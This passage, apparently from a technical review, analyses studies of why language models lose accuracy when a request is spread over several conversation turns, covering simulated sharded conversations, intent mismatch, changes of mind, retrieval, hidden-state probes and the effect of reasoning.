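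Comparing models of different depths gives a rough test of whether the pull towards the start determines accuracy. More layers should strengthen the pull, and larger models usually have more layers (in the Qwen2.5 family, 28 at 7 billion parameters and 80 at 72 billion), so if the pull determined accuracy, larger models should depend more on position. But in Li and colleagues' 2026 test, Qwen3-235B had a smaller accuracy gap between its best and worst positions than Qwen3-1.7B in all four languages. This doesn't refute the theory of influence, because larger models may also mix in less attention per layer, which would offset the depth. However, one can't predict the size of the accuracy gap from the number of layers.

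A U-shaped accuracy curve does not require the causal mask, as Flan-UL2's results on long inputs showed. Another explanation is that the curve comes from what a model has to learn in training, which only training experiments can test properly. This is compatible with the architectural explanation, because training may leave an architectural bias in place where removing it would not help the model predict the training text.

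These theories explain much less about conversations. They take the input as given, and none of them includes a model that reads its own earlier replies. In the pastry chat, the user's latest correction was always near the end of the context, where a U-shaped bias would favour it over the invented croissant. Dilution is also a weak explanation when the whole exchange is short. The bounds on rivals could still apply, but they assume the rivals' scores are random, so they can't explain why a model would prefer its own guess to the user's correction, or why it guessed at all.

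## Simulated conversations in which the request arrives in pieces

The pastry chat is one of more than 200,000 conversations that Laban and colleagues simulated with 15 models. They gave each model the same tasks both in a single prompt and in pieces, one piece per turn, and compared the scores. Most of the conversations fit within 8,000 tokens, and even the longest task, summarising about 20 documents, stays under 20,000, so the results provide little evidence about long inputs.

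### Splitting an instruction

Laban and colleagues took instructions from existing tests in which the model gets the whole task at once. They used GPT-4o to split each instruction into small units of information and reword each unit as something a person might type in a chat. The first of these "shards" states the general aim, and the others can come in any order. They dropped any instruction that produced fewer than three shards.

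To check that no information had been lost, the researchers ran each instruction ten times as originally written, ten times with the pieces as a list, and ten times with the list shuffled. They kept an instruction only if both lists scored at least 80% of what the original did. They then reviewed the remaining instructions by hand, which left about 600, or roughly 100 per task.

Laban and colleagues illustrate the result with a school maths problem. Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The table shows the five pieces in one possible order, with the best answer a careful reader could give at each turn.

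| Turn | What the user reveals | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user wants to know how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight | None |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. A model that answers at turn 1 has to invent all the numbers. Three hours is a reasonable answer at turn 4, but the model has to abandon it at turn 5, when the user mentions the melting.

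### The simulated user and the scoring

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given all the pieces and the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits best and rewords it slightly. Its prompt describes a lazy user in a hurry, who reveals at most one piece per turn, never repeats a piece and never asks a question. If the pieces don't answer a question from the model, the user replies with something like "I don't know".

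GPT-4o-mini also classifies each reply as one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. It extracts the answer from each attempt, which is then scored using the original test's method. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the user has no pieces left, and it receives the score of its best attempt.

This scoring favours the conversations. A model can make up to five attempts when the request is split into five pieces, but only one when it arrives in a single prompt. The simulation also stops at the first correct answer, so the model can't later replace it with a wrong one. A real user who didn't know the answer couldn't tell which attempt to trust.

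Two of the six tasks, writing captions and summaries, don't need GPT-4o-mini to play the user, because the model has to produce an updated answer every turn. For the other four, Laban and colleagues inspected 200 conversations by hand. The simulated user revealed exactly one full piece in 96% of the turns they checked, and about 98% of the conversations had no error serious enough to invalidate them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that 98.6% of 2,317 messages from an adapted version of the simulator conveyed their piece of the task. The simulator's mistakes are therefore far too rare to explain the results.

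### The 39% drop

The main experiment compares three ways of giving the task. FULL is the original prompt, CONCAT lists the pieces in one prompt, and SHARDED reveals them one per turn. Every model ran each instruction ten times in each condition, at temperature 1. The table gives the average scores across all models, calculated from the published results.

| Task | What the model writes | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
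|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database | A database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Actions | Commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Math | The answer to a school maths problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summary | A summary with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

In the first four tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. Captions get a BLEU score, which measures how much their wording overlaps with captions written by people, so even a good caption can score far below 100. Another language model grades the summaries. Two of the 15 models couldn't do the summary task because their context windows were too small.

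Laban and colleagues report an average drop of 39% from FULL to SHARDED. This is an average of relative losses, not a fall of 39 points. For each model and task, they divided the SHARDED score by the FULL score, then averaged these shares over the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models they tested, had these results:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SHARDED as a share of FULL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
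| Code | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 | 69.9% |
| Database | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 | 45.0% |
| Actions | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 | 37.1% |
| Data-to-text | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 84.3% |
| Math | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 | 71.3% |
| Summary | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 | 79.8% |

The shares in the last column average about 64.5%, so Gemini's loss was 35.5%. Averaging the scores before dividing would give a loss of 39.5%, because Gemini's largest losses were on two tasks with high scores. The study's introduction describes the overall result as a fall from 90% to 65%. Those numbers don't match the published scores, in which no task averages more than about 60 in SHARDED conversations.

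The loss was smallest for Llama 4 Scout, at 34%, and largest for OLMo-2-13B, at nearly 50%. Strong models didn't have much of an advantage. The small model Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.5%, only two points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the rest. Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task, not in all of them, as Laban and colleagues write. The exception is Cohere's Command-A, whose caption score rose from 27.7 to 27.9.

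All of these models are now old. The study won one of the two top awards at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) praise its experimental design and mention concerns about dated models, but they consider its conclusions still relevant. Others can repeat the simulations with the published code, Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026). In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) used the same three conditions for factual questions with ten models, some much newer, and found a smaller drop of 17% when the models answered from memory.

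### What CONCAT rules out

The models' CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of their FULL scores. The rewording and any information lost in the splitting therefore explain little of the 39% drop. CONCAT scores were high partly because Laban and colleagues had discarded instructions that scored badly as a list, but the SHARDED conversations use the same instructions, so the comparison is still fair. Rewording hurt small models more, and on the code and database tasks it lowered the average model's score by about 8 or 9%.

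In SHARDED, unlike in CONCAT, the request is spread over several turns and the model has to reply before it has all the details. A small test with a seventh task, translation, suggests that several turns alone don't cause the loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated 30 ten-sentence German texts, either all at once or with two new sentences per turn. GPT-4o's BLEU score was 35.9 with the whole text and 40.9 over several turns, and GPT-4o-mini's scores were 41.7 and 42.1.

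The model can translate each pair of sentences without guessing what comes next, whereas a new piece of the snowball problem can change the whole answer. Laban and colleagues expect models to get lost mainly on tasks like the snowball problem. However, the test covers only two models and one task, and BLEU may miss errors in how the sentences of a translation fit together.

### Aptitude and unreliability

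An average score can fall because a model fails some tasks every time or because it fails many tasks some of the time. Laban and colleagues use the repeated runs to tell these apart. If *N* runs of one instruction give the scores *S*₁ to *S_N*, the average performance *P*, the aptitude *A* and the unreliability *U* are

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

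Aptitude is the model's near-best score on an instruction, and unreliability is the gap between its near-best and near-worst scores. The researchers calculate both for each instruction and then average them across instructions.

The paper explains the difference with an imaginary set of ten instructions, each run ten times, on which the average score falls from 90 in FULL to 60 in SHARDED.

| Case | Results | *P* | *A* | *U* |
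|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Nine instructions always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| SHARDED, lower aptitude | Six always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| SHARDED, lower reliability | Nine right in six or seven runs, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| SHARDED, both | Three always right, five right in six runs, two always wrong | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(For the last case, the study gives an unreliability of 60, but its own formula gives 50, since only five of the ten instructions have mixed results.)

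Aptitude fell by about 16% on average from FULL to SHARDED, and unreliability rose by 112%. In SHARDED conversations, the gap between a model's good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. The strongest models lost the most reliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 to 50 and GPT-4.1's from 14 to 47. OLMo-2-13B's rose only from 47 to 48 because it was already so unreliable with a single prompt, but its aptitude fell from 67 to 50.

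These measures can make a general decline look like a pure loss of reliability. When answers are either right or wrong, the usual way of calculating percentiles gives an unreliability of 100 for any instruction the model gets right in two to eight of ten runs. If a model's chance of success on every instruction fell from 95% to 60%, its expected unreliability would rise from about 12 to about 96, while its aptitude would stay near 100. So the small drop in aptitude shows that the models could still solve most of the tasks in some runs, but not that the typical run was nearly as good as before.

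### Unreliability at temperature zero

Laban and colleagues tested whether a lower temperature makes a model's conversations more alike. They ran each of 40 instructions 20 times per setting. In SHARDED conversations, they could also change the temperature of the simulated user. The table gives the unreliability of two models.

| Condition | GPT-4o, temperature 1 | GPT-4o, temperature 0 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 1 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0 |
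|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| CONCAT | 20.2 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| SHARDED, user at 1 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| SHARDED, user at 0 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |

Even with the temperature of both the model and the simulated user set to zero, unreliability in the conversations stayed around 30, since tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change an early token. These settings did reduce unreliability by 28% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-4o-mini, so Laban and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call a lower temperature ineffective. With real users, however, developers can set only the model's temperature. Lowering it while the simulated user stayed at one helped GPT-4o somewhat and GPT-4o-mini not at all.

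### Patterns in the conversation logs

Laban and colleagues looked for causes by searching the logs of the main experiment for patterns associated with low scores. One pattern was answering too early, which they could study only for code and maths because the models usually attempted an answer in the first turn of the other tasks. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when their first attempt came in the last fifth rather than the first, though some did not improve steadily in between.

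An early attempt shouldn't lower the score by itself, since the user still reveals everything else and the best attempt counts. Laban and colleagues suspect that an early answer contains wrong assumptions, which then conflict with what the user says later. The pastry chat fits this explanation. But models may also wait longer to answer when the instructions are easier, and the stopping rule may create part of the difference. A conversation ends with the first correct answer, so a correct first attempt always comes in the last turn. If the researchers measured timing against the turns that actually took place, all correct first attempts would automatically fall in the last fifth of the conversation.

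Answers also grew longer with each attempt. In code, database queries and summaries, the first attempt was about as long as an answer to a single prompt. In every task analysed (all but maths and actions), the final answer was 20 to 300% longer than the single-prompt answer. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED conversations and 668 in FULL. Laban and colleagues call this "answer bloat" and attribute it to old assumptions that the model never removes, like the four invented pastries. In the summary task, models often exceeded a 300-word limit that they mostly followed when given everything in one prompt.

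Longer replies generally went with lower scores. For each model and instruction, the researchers sorted the ten runs by average reply length. The fifth with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 points and the fifth with the longest averaged 35.6, with the widest gap in code and database queries. The actions task was the only one where longer replies went with higher scores. Harder instructions can't explain the gap, because the comparison holds the model and instruction constant. But success may cause shorter replies rather than the reverse, because a conversation that succeeds early stops before the replies get longer.

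The summary task also shows which turns a model draws on, because each turn brings new documents and the summary has to cite them. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first. Documents from the second and third turns got the fewest, at 8% each, and the share then rose gradually towards the eighth. Laban and colleagues compare this to the lost-in-the-middle pattern, although the low point comes soon after the start and the model mostly cites recent documents more. By the eighth turn, the model may also be revising its own earlier summaries, so a document's position in the context isn't the only possible reason the model neglects it.

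These patterns are all correlations, so researchers have to change the model's earlier replies to find out whether early guesses cause the later failures. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses the same kind of simulated conversation to examine how much a model's own previous replies affect its later behaviour when the user's messages stay the same.

### Requests split into only two pieces

People rarely reveal a request in the smallest possible pieces, so Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions that they had split into eight pieces each and had GPT-4o merge the pieces into seven, six and so on down to two. The version with one piece is CONCAT. All versions of an instruction contained the same task, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran each version ten times.

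| Number of pieces | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, aptitude | 100 | 87 | 91 | 91 | 94 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, unreliability | 19 | 49 | 46 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 68 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, aptitude | 90 | 68 | 77 | 74 | 65 | 68 | 65 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini, unreliability | 32 | 45 | 65 | 58 | 53 | 59 | 56 | 56 |

GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 when the request came in one piece to 49 when it came in two, with only one earlier reply in the context, so the failure doesn't require a long conversation. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces hardly matters once there is more than one, and that models become more reliable only when they get everything at once. But GPT-4o's unreliability rose another 22 points between two pieces and eight.

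The test is also limited as evidence about ordinary requests because it uses instructions with eight pieces, while a typical instruction in the study has three to five. When such a complex instruction is split in two, the first message leaves out several details, so the model can make many mistakes in its first reply. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why most of the decline appears with two pieces. Splitting a simpler request in two might do less harm. Including simpler instructions would test this, but the number of pieces would then vary with the difficulty of the task.

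### How realistic the simulated user is

Laban and colleagues believe that their experiments underestimate how often models get lost with real users. Their simulated user states the aim at the start, has supplied every detail by the end, and never gives up in frustration. Real users often leave details out. In an experiment they cite, people asked to convey a fully specified task through a chat did so in full only 34% of the time. The scoring also makes the conversations look better because it counts the best of several attempts.

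Other features make the simulation harder than real use. The simulated user gives at most one piece per turn, so a model that asks for all the missing details at once still gets only one. Laban and colleagues describe this as potentially unrealistic and adversarial, and they note that requests with minor gaps are as common in public chat logs as those with severe ones. The models also had no warning that details might be missing, but this probably matters little. When the researchers added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it should expect incomplete requests and could ask questions, its average over four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

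The simulated user also never repeats a piece, though real people often do. In the real conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) analysed, people repeated 38.8% of the details of their request on average, and a third of their messages contained nothing new. Repetition probably helps, since Laban and colleagues found that models did better when the user restated earlier pieces. But some people may repeat themselves because the model ignored what they said.

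*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which Laban co-wrote, offers some support for the view that real users are harder to serve. It tested GPT-4o with a simulated user trained to behave like real ones. On maths, GPT-4o scored 0.46 with this user and 0.83 to 0.85 with ordinary chatbots playing the user. But the trained user conveyed only 76.5% of the request, compared with more than 95% for the chatbots, and a model can't reliably solve a maths problem when some of the numbers are missing. On code, where the trained user left out only slightly more than the chatbots, GPT-4o scored 0.63 with it and about 0.70 with them.

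The real effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 39%. It also depends on the mix of requests that users make. The simulation includes only English-language tasks that split into at least three pieces and have an answer that can be scored. Laban and colleagues did not test creative writing or other open-ended requests, where a model's early guess may do less harm because there is no single correct result.

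## Experiments that separate the causes of failure in conversation

In a conversation, unlike in a single prompt that lists all the requirements, the model has to reply before it has all the information, its replies stay in the context, and the user may suggest ideas and then drop them. Researchers have since tried to find out which of these differences make models less reliable.

### The intent-mismatch argument

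In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail in conversation because of a misunderstanding between user and model. They consider early guessing a reasonable strategy, because training with human feedback rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones. A model given an incomplete request therefore works out what a typical user would want and answers that. This causes problems when the actual user wants something else. The user may mean the next part of the request as a correction, but the model may take it as approval of its guess.

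They split performance into inferring the user's intent and executing the task. If *C* is the conversation so far, *I* a possible intent and *R* a reply, then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here *P*(*I* | *C*) is the probability that the model assigns to an intent after reading the conversation, and *P*(*R* | *I*) is the probability that it writes this reply if that is the intent. If a model understands only half of its tasks and solves 90% of those, it will get about 45% right, although its skill at the tasks hasn't changed.

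Liu and colleagues argue that scale and better training alone can't close this gap. A vague message fits many intents, and the context doesn't contain enough information to pick out the right one. A larger model only gets better at guessing what the average user means. On this theory, the missing information has to come from another source, such as a record of how the same user has expressed things before.

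Their remedy is a "mediator", a language model that reads the transcript and a few rules and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant answers only this request. Another model derives the rules by comparing failed conversations with single prompts that succeeded on the same tasks. The researchers gave it five examples of each type of task and left those examples out of the test. The table gives average scores over five runs on four of the original tasks (code, database, actions and maths).

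| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SHARDED with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(GPT-5.2's printed average for FULL is 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.) The mediator recovered 57% to 62% of each model's loss. In this experiment, the user revealed the pieces in a logical order, so a jumbled order can't have caused the losses.

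### Whether information is missing

Missing information can't explain why the final answer is wrong. Some information is missing early in a conversation, but the user has stated every requirement by the last turn. The model's own replies can't make the intent harder to identify in principle, because an ideal reader could ignore them. Models can also identify the intent from the pieces alone, since they kept about 95% of their FULL score in CONCAT.

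Liu and colleagues concede part of this when they discuss Mem0, a memory program that stores facts about the user and retrieves the relevant ones. Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 56.5. They conclude that the model usually has the facts but can't infer how the user wants them applied. This is evidence against simple forgetting, but hard to reconcile with their argument that the context lacks the necessary information.

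The mediator can write a complete request only because the transcript already contains all the parts of one. Its rules don't seem to capture much about individual users. The same simulated user takes part in every conversation, and the published sample of rules consists mostly of instructions to collect the user's facts and ignore the assistant's replies.

The mediator also both spells out the user's intent and hides the assistant's earlier guesses from the assistant. Hiding the guesses could explain its success as well as clarifying the intent could. The formula can't distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that the rest of the conversation no longer affects the reply once the intent is known. A model might understand that Andrew baked cinnamon rolls and still carry the croissant into its total.

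The claim about training doesn't follow either, because the theory describes how a model with fixed weights falls back on typical intents. Training could teach a model to make better use of the messages it already has. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* reports that further training raised the accuracy of four open models in split conversations.

Liu and colleagues support their theory by stating that performance falls by about 60% in the earlier data, whatever the model. That is almost certainly the share of performance the models kept, because Laban and colleagues reported an average drop of 39%. The introduction to *Intent Mismatch* puts the same drop at about 30%, and the three models in the paper's own experiment lost between 36% and 47%. The losses are fairly similar across models, as the theory predicts, but similar training methods could produce the same pattern even if the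 models did not share a picture of the average user.

### Changes of mind

People also propose changes and then decide against them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* tested this with eight models on 414 of the original coding, database, action and maths tasks. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, and the user wants to know the cost. After the user mentions the 4 bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways. The table gives the average accuracy over all the tasks.

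| Two messages inserted | Correct answer in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | 55.43% |
| Two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.00% |
| The user proposes 2 bags and accepts the change | $150 | 49.88% |
| The user proposes 2 bags and rejects the change | $300 | 47.37% |

With the whole task in one prompt, the models averaged 91.73%, and spreading it over several turns lowered the average by 36.30 points. An accepted change lowered it by another 5.55 points, and a rejected change by another 8.06. Much of this further drop seems to come from the interruption itself, because two questions that changed nothing lowered the average by 4.43 points. The experiment scores only the final reply, so a model gets no credit for an earlier correct attempt, unlike in the original simulation. It also has no CONCAT version, so the 36.30 points include any harm from rewording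 the task.

The researchers also put the proposal and the decision at the end of a complete single prompt. An accepted change lowered accuracy by 5.74 points compared with stating the revised task directly, and a rejected change lowered it by 7.52 points compared with the original prompt. These losses are about as large as those in the conversations, although the prompt contains no earlier replies and the model has nothing to guess. The rejected number seems to act as a competing statement even within a single prompt.

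One of GPT-5.6 Luna's mistakes shows how this happens. Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus and then rejects the idea, so the correct answer is that Jairus earns $6 more than Jenny. The model used $0.90 and answered $8.

The paper calls this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion. To see how common it is, the researchers looked at tasks that a model got right in the uninterrupted conversation but wrong after a change of mind. Across ten models, the rejected proposal appeared in 59.63% of the wrong answers after a rejection, and the old requirement appeared in 30.97% of the wrong answers after an accepted change. The automatic check counts any appearance in the reply, even in an explanation, so some of these errors may have had other causes.

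Repeated changes lowered accuracy more. Four proposals in a row, all rejected, reduced the accuracy of four small open models by an average of 20.77 points, compared with 8.13 points for the same number of extra messages with clarifying questions. Four more pairs of questions after the decision lowered accuracy by another 2.72 points following a rejection and 3.50 following an acceptance.

### Models from 2026 in split conversations

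The same experiment includes several recent models. The table compares their accuracy when the task came in one prompt with their accuracy in an uninterrupted conversation.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one prompt | Split | DeepSeek V4 Flash, one prompt | Split | Claude Sonnet 5, one prompt | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.0 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Math | 95.1 | 76.7 | 98.1 | 56.3 | 95.1 | 65.0 |
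| Database | 94.4 | 43.0 | 92.5 | 36.4 | 94.4 | 42.1 |
| Actions | 86.5 | 41.3 | 94.2 | 37.5 | 95.2 | 51.0 |

On code, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash have almost closed the gap, and both kept at least 85% accuracy in all four versions of the conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 39.4% on split coding tasks in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. The two tests differ in their details, but a difference of more than 45 points probably reflects real progress. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* suggests that recent work on coding assistants may be responsible for it.

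Not every recent model has made this progress. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy on code fell from 88% to 58% when the user asked two clarifying questions. The changes in the coding tasks were also simple, since the user only proposed a new name for the function. Changes to what the function should do might reduce accuracy more.

The other three tasks show no such recovery. All three models lost more than half of their accuracy on database queries, and their losses on actions were nearly as large or larger. The database scores are suspiciously similar. Five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% on the split tasks, despite large differences in size and age, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 43.8% in the original study. The models may all fail the same tasks mainly because of the test rather than the models themselves. For example, the simulated user may tend to state a detail unclearly. However, Gemini's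 accuracy didn't fall when it received the pieces as a list, so any such problem would have to arise in the conversation itself. Comparing which tasks each model failed would help to test this explanation.

### Rewording and turns when the model can search

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. In a conversation, the search program may have only a fragment of the question. Handa and Azad therefore repeated their test of ten models with seven search methods, using 750 questions that require several facts. One question, "Who married a man who starred in Marcus Welby, M.D.?", was split into a message about finding out who married someone, then one about a man who starred in something, and then one naming the programme.

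CONCAT separates the loss caused by rewording from the loss across turns. Scores are in F1 points, which measure how well an answer's words match those of the reference answer. The table shows three of the methods and the result without search. The search program received all the user's messages so far.

| Search method | FULL score | Loss from rewording | Further loss across turns | Total loss |
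|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25 (matches words) | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (compares vectors for meaning) | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG (extracts names first) | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

A negative number is a gain. With BM25, all of the final loss comes from rewording. BM25 found 45.6% of the needed passages with the original question but 18.6% with the list, presumably because the list is full of vague words such as "someone" and "something". Searching again on every turn gave it more chances, and it found 35.3% over a whole conversation. HippoRAG uses a language model to extract names from the question before it searches. Rewording hardly affected its results, but it lost more across the turns.

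Even without search, rewording caused more of the average loss than the turns did, whereas in the original benchmark it had only a minor effect. Small models partly explain this difference. Llama-3.1-8B kept only 67% of its score when it received the list, while Gemma-4-31B kept 98%. Comparing only FULL with SHARDED can therefore exaggerate how badly a small model handles conversation. However, the scoring again counts the best attempt, which hides part of the loss across turns.

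With search, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7 points on average, from 44.3 to 43.6. Llama-3.3-70B started 5.1 points ahead of Gemma and finished almost level with it. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions but lost 5.4 points. Gemma's small loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that every model must fail in conversation until it learns the individual user's habits. But Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0. Its best runs improved and its worst runs got worse, a change that a user would notice but that doesn't show in the average.

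Handa and Azad also compared 54,876 pairs of runs in which the search had found every needed passage both for the full question and in the conversation. The average score was still 11.6 points lower in the conversations. They take this as evidence that models fail to combine facts from different turns, but some of the loss may have a simpler cause. According to the study's description, the model reads the messages and replies so far and the results of the latest search, but not the passages from earlier searches. The contents of a passage found in the second turn may therefore be missing by the fourth unless the model mentioned them in a reply. That information would be missing from the context because of the search system's design, not because of the user.

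### Internal signs of an incomplete request

A model that guesses too early may fail to detect that information is missing, or it may detect this and answer anyway. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, looked for a signal of missing information in the model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute. They wrote 423 short conversations and labelled the user turns, 1,661 in all, as incomplete until the user had given all the essential details. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the hidden state just before the model replies.

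The researchers tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random incomplete turn above a random complete one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on these conversations scored about 0.93, but the turn's position relative to the end of the conversation predicts the label just as well. When the researchers compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes scored between 0.76 and 0.86, and a classifier that counted words in the user's messages averaged 0.79. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether a turn is complete, but the experiment doesn't show that the model has inferred anything that can't be predicted from the user's wording.

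Probes trained on single unanswerable questions did much worse in conversations. In the middle and late layers, where these probes work best on single questions, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. Even in the best layers, the probes classified the request as complete too early in 74% to 98% of the conversations, usually by one or two turns. A model's internal signal for "this question lacks a number" seems to differ when the question is spread over a conversation.

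The model's own replies may be part of the reason. For Granite, a model from IBM, removing them from the context raised the best score of the single-question probe from 0.789 to 0.829. The change is small, and Kamiński and colleagues report this comparison only for Granite. It suggests that earlier replies shift the internal signal slightly. It does not show that the shift causes wrong answers, because the researchers read the hidden states without altering them.

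They also tried making the model ask a clarifying question whenever the probe indicated that something was missing. A simulated user answered each question. The table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct answer. In the "true labels" column, the model asked exactly when the request was incomplete.

| Model | No intervention | Probe decides | True labels decide |
|---|---|---|---|
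| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 59.8% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 50.6% | 58.4% | 66.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |

Asking questions at random moments, at the same rate as the probe, left success 14 to 28 points lower than with the probe's timing. Well-timed questions helped some models but hurt Qwen, even when the timing was perfect, so failing to notice a missing detail can't be the whole problem. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining difficulty lies in how the models use the user's answers.

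They also found that early answers did little harm. In the conversations where the probe decided, each model's success rates with and without a premature answer were within 4 points of each other. In one example, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, gives away a quarter and sells the rest at $2 each. Qwen calculated $144 before it knew about the donation but, unlike the model in the pastry chat, corrected its answer to $108 when the user mentioned it.

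This conflicts with the logs of Laban and colleagues, where early attempts were associated with low scores, although their stopping rule may have created some of that pattern. The muffin problem is easier to repair because the early answer left out a step but invented nothing. A guess may do lasting harm only when it adds invented details that the model must later remove. Neither study separates these two kinds of early answer. An experiment could do so by writing the model's first reply for it, once with a partial calculation and once with invented facts, while keeping the user's messages the same.

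## Experiments that vary how much a model reasons before answering

Reasoning tokens could help with both long inputs and long conversations. A model that finds the relevant clause in a long contract can copy it into its reasoning, which puts it right next to the answer. In the pastry chat, a model that reasoned first might have noticed that the user hadn't said what Andrew baked. But reasoning also lengthens the context and gives the model more chances to invent something.

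Some software removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, as in the set-up that *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes. The model can then see an earlier guess, or its doubts about that guess, only if the visible reply included them. For example, if a model reasons that it is only assuming the food is croissants but replies with just a calorie count, the next turn contains the count without the warning.

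### Reasoning models in split conversations

Two of the 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested were reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In SHARDED conversations, o3 kept 64.1% of its FULL performance and DeepSeek-R1 kept 60.8%. The other 13 models kept between 50.5% and 66.1%, averaging 60.8%. The reasoning models also became about as unreliable as the rest, with unreliability rising from 21 to 50 for o3 and from 15 to 51 for DeepSeek-R1.

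Laban and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning alone doesn't help a model handle a conversation. They suggest long replies may be part of the reason. The reasoning models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with the user's requirements.

Results from only two models can't show whether reasoning helps, because those models also differ from the others in training and size, and neither was tested with its reasoning switched off. The other 13 scores vary so much that reasoning could have raised or lowered results by seven or eight points without the effect standing out. The comparison group also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google presents as a thinking model. In more recent results, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly closed the gap on code, though not on other tasks, but these results don't show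 how much of that progress came from reasoning.

A better test is to run the same model with more and with less reasoning. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) did this with Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B on a collection of conversation tests. Thinking raised both models' average scores slightly, mostly through tasks that need logical deduction, but made them worse at following strict instructions. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared five model families with thinking on and off. The gains from thinking were generally larger on tasks that required remembering and carrying out what the user had said, and close to zero on tasks that required holding back from an action.

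The effect was much larger in *Sanzaru* (2026), a cooperative game in which teammates know different things and have to act on a bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash won 20.4% of 216 games without thinking, 30.6% with up to 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no limit. Limited thinking also increased losses from wrong actions, from 97 to 109, but only because fewer teams ran out of time. Of the games that ended in a right or wrong action, the team was right in 31% without thinking and 38% with limited thinking.

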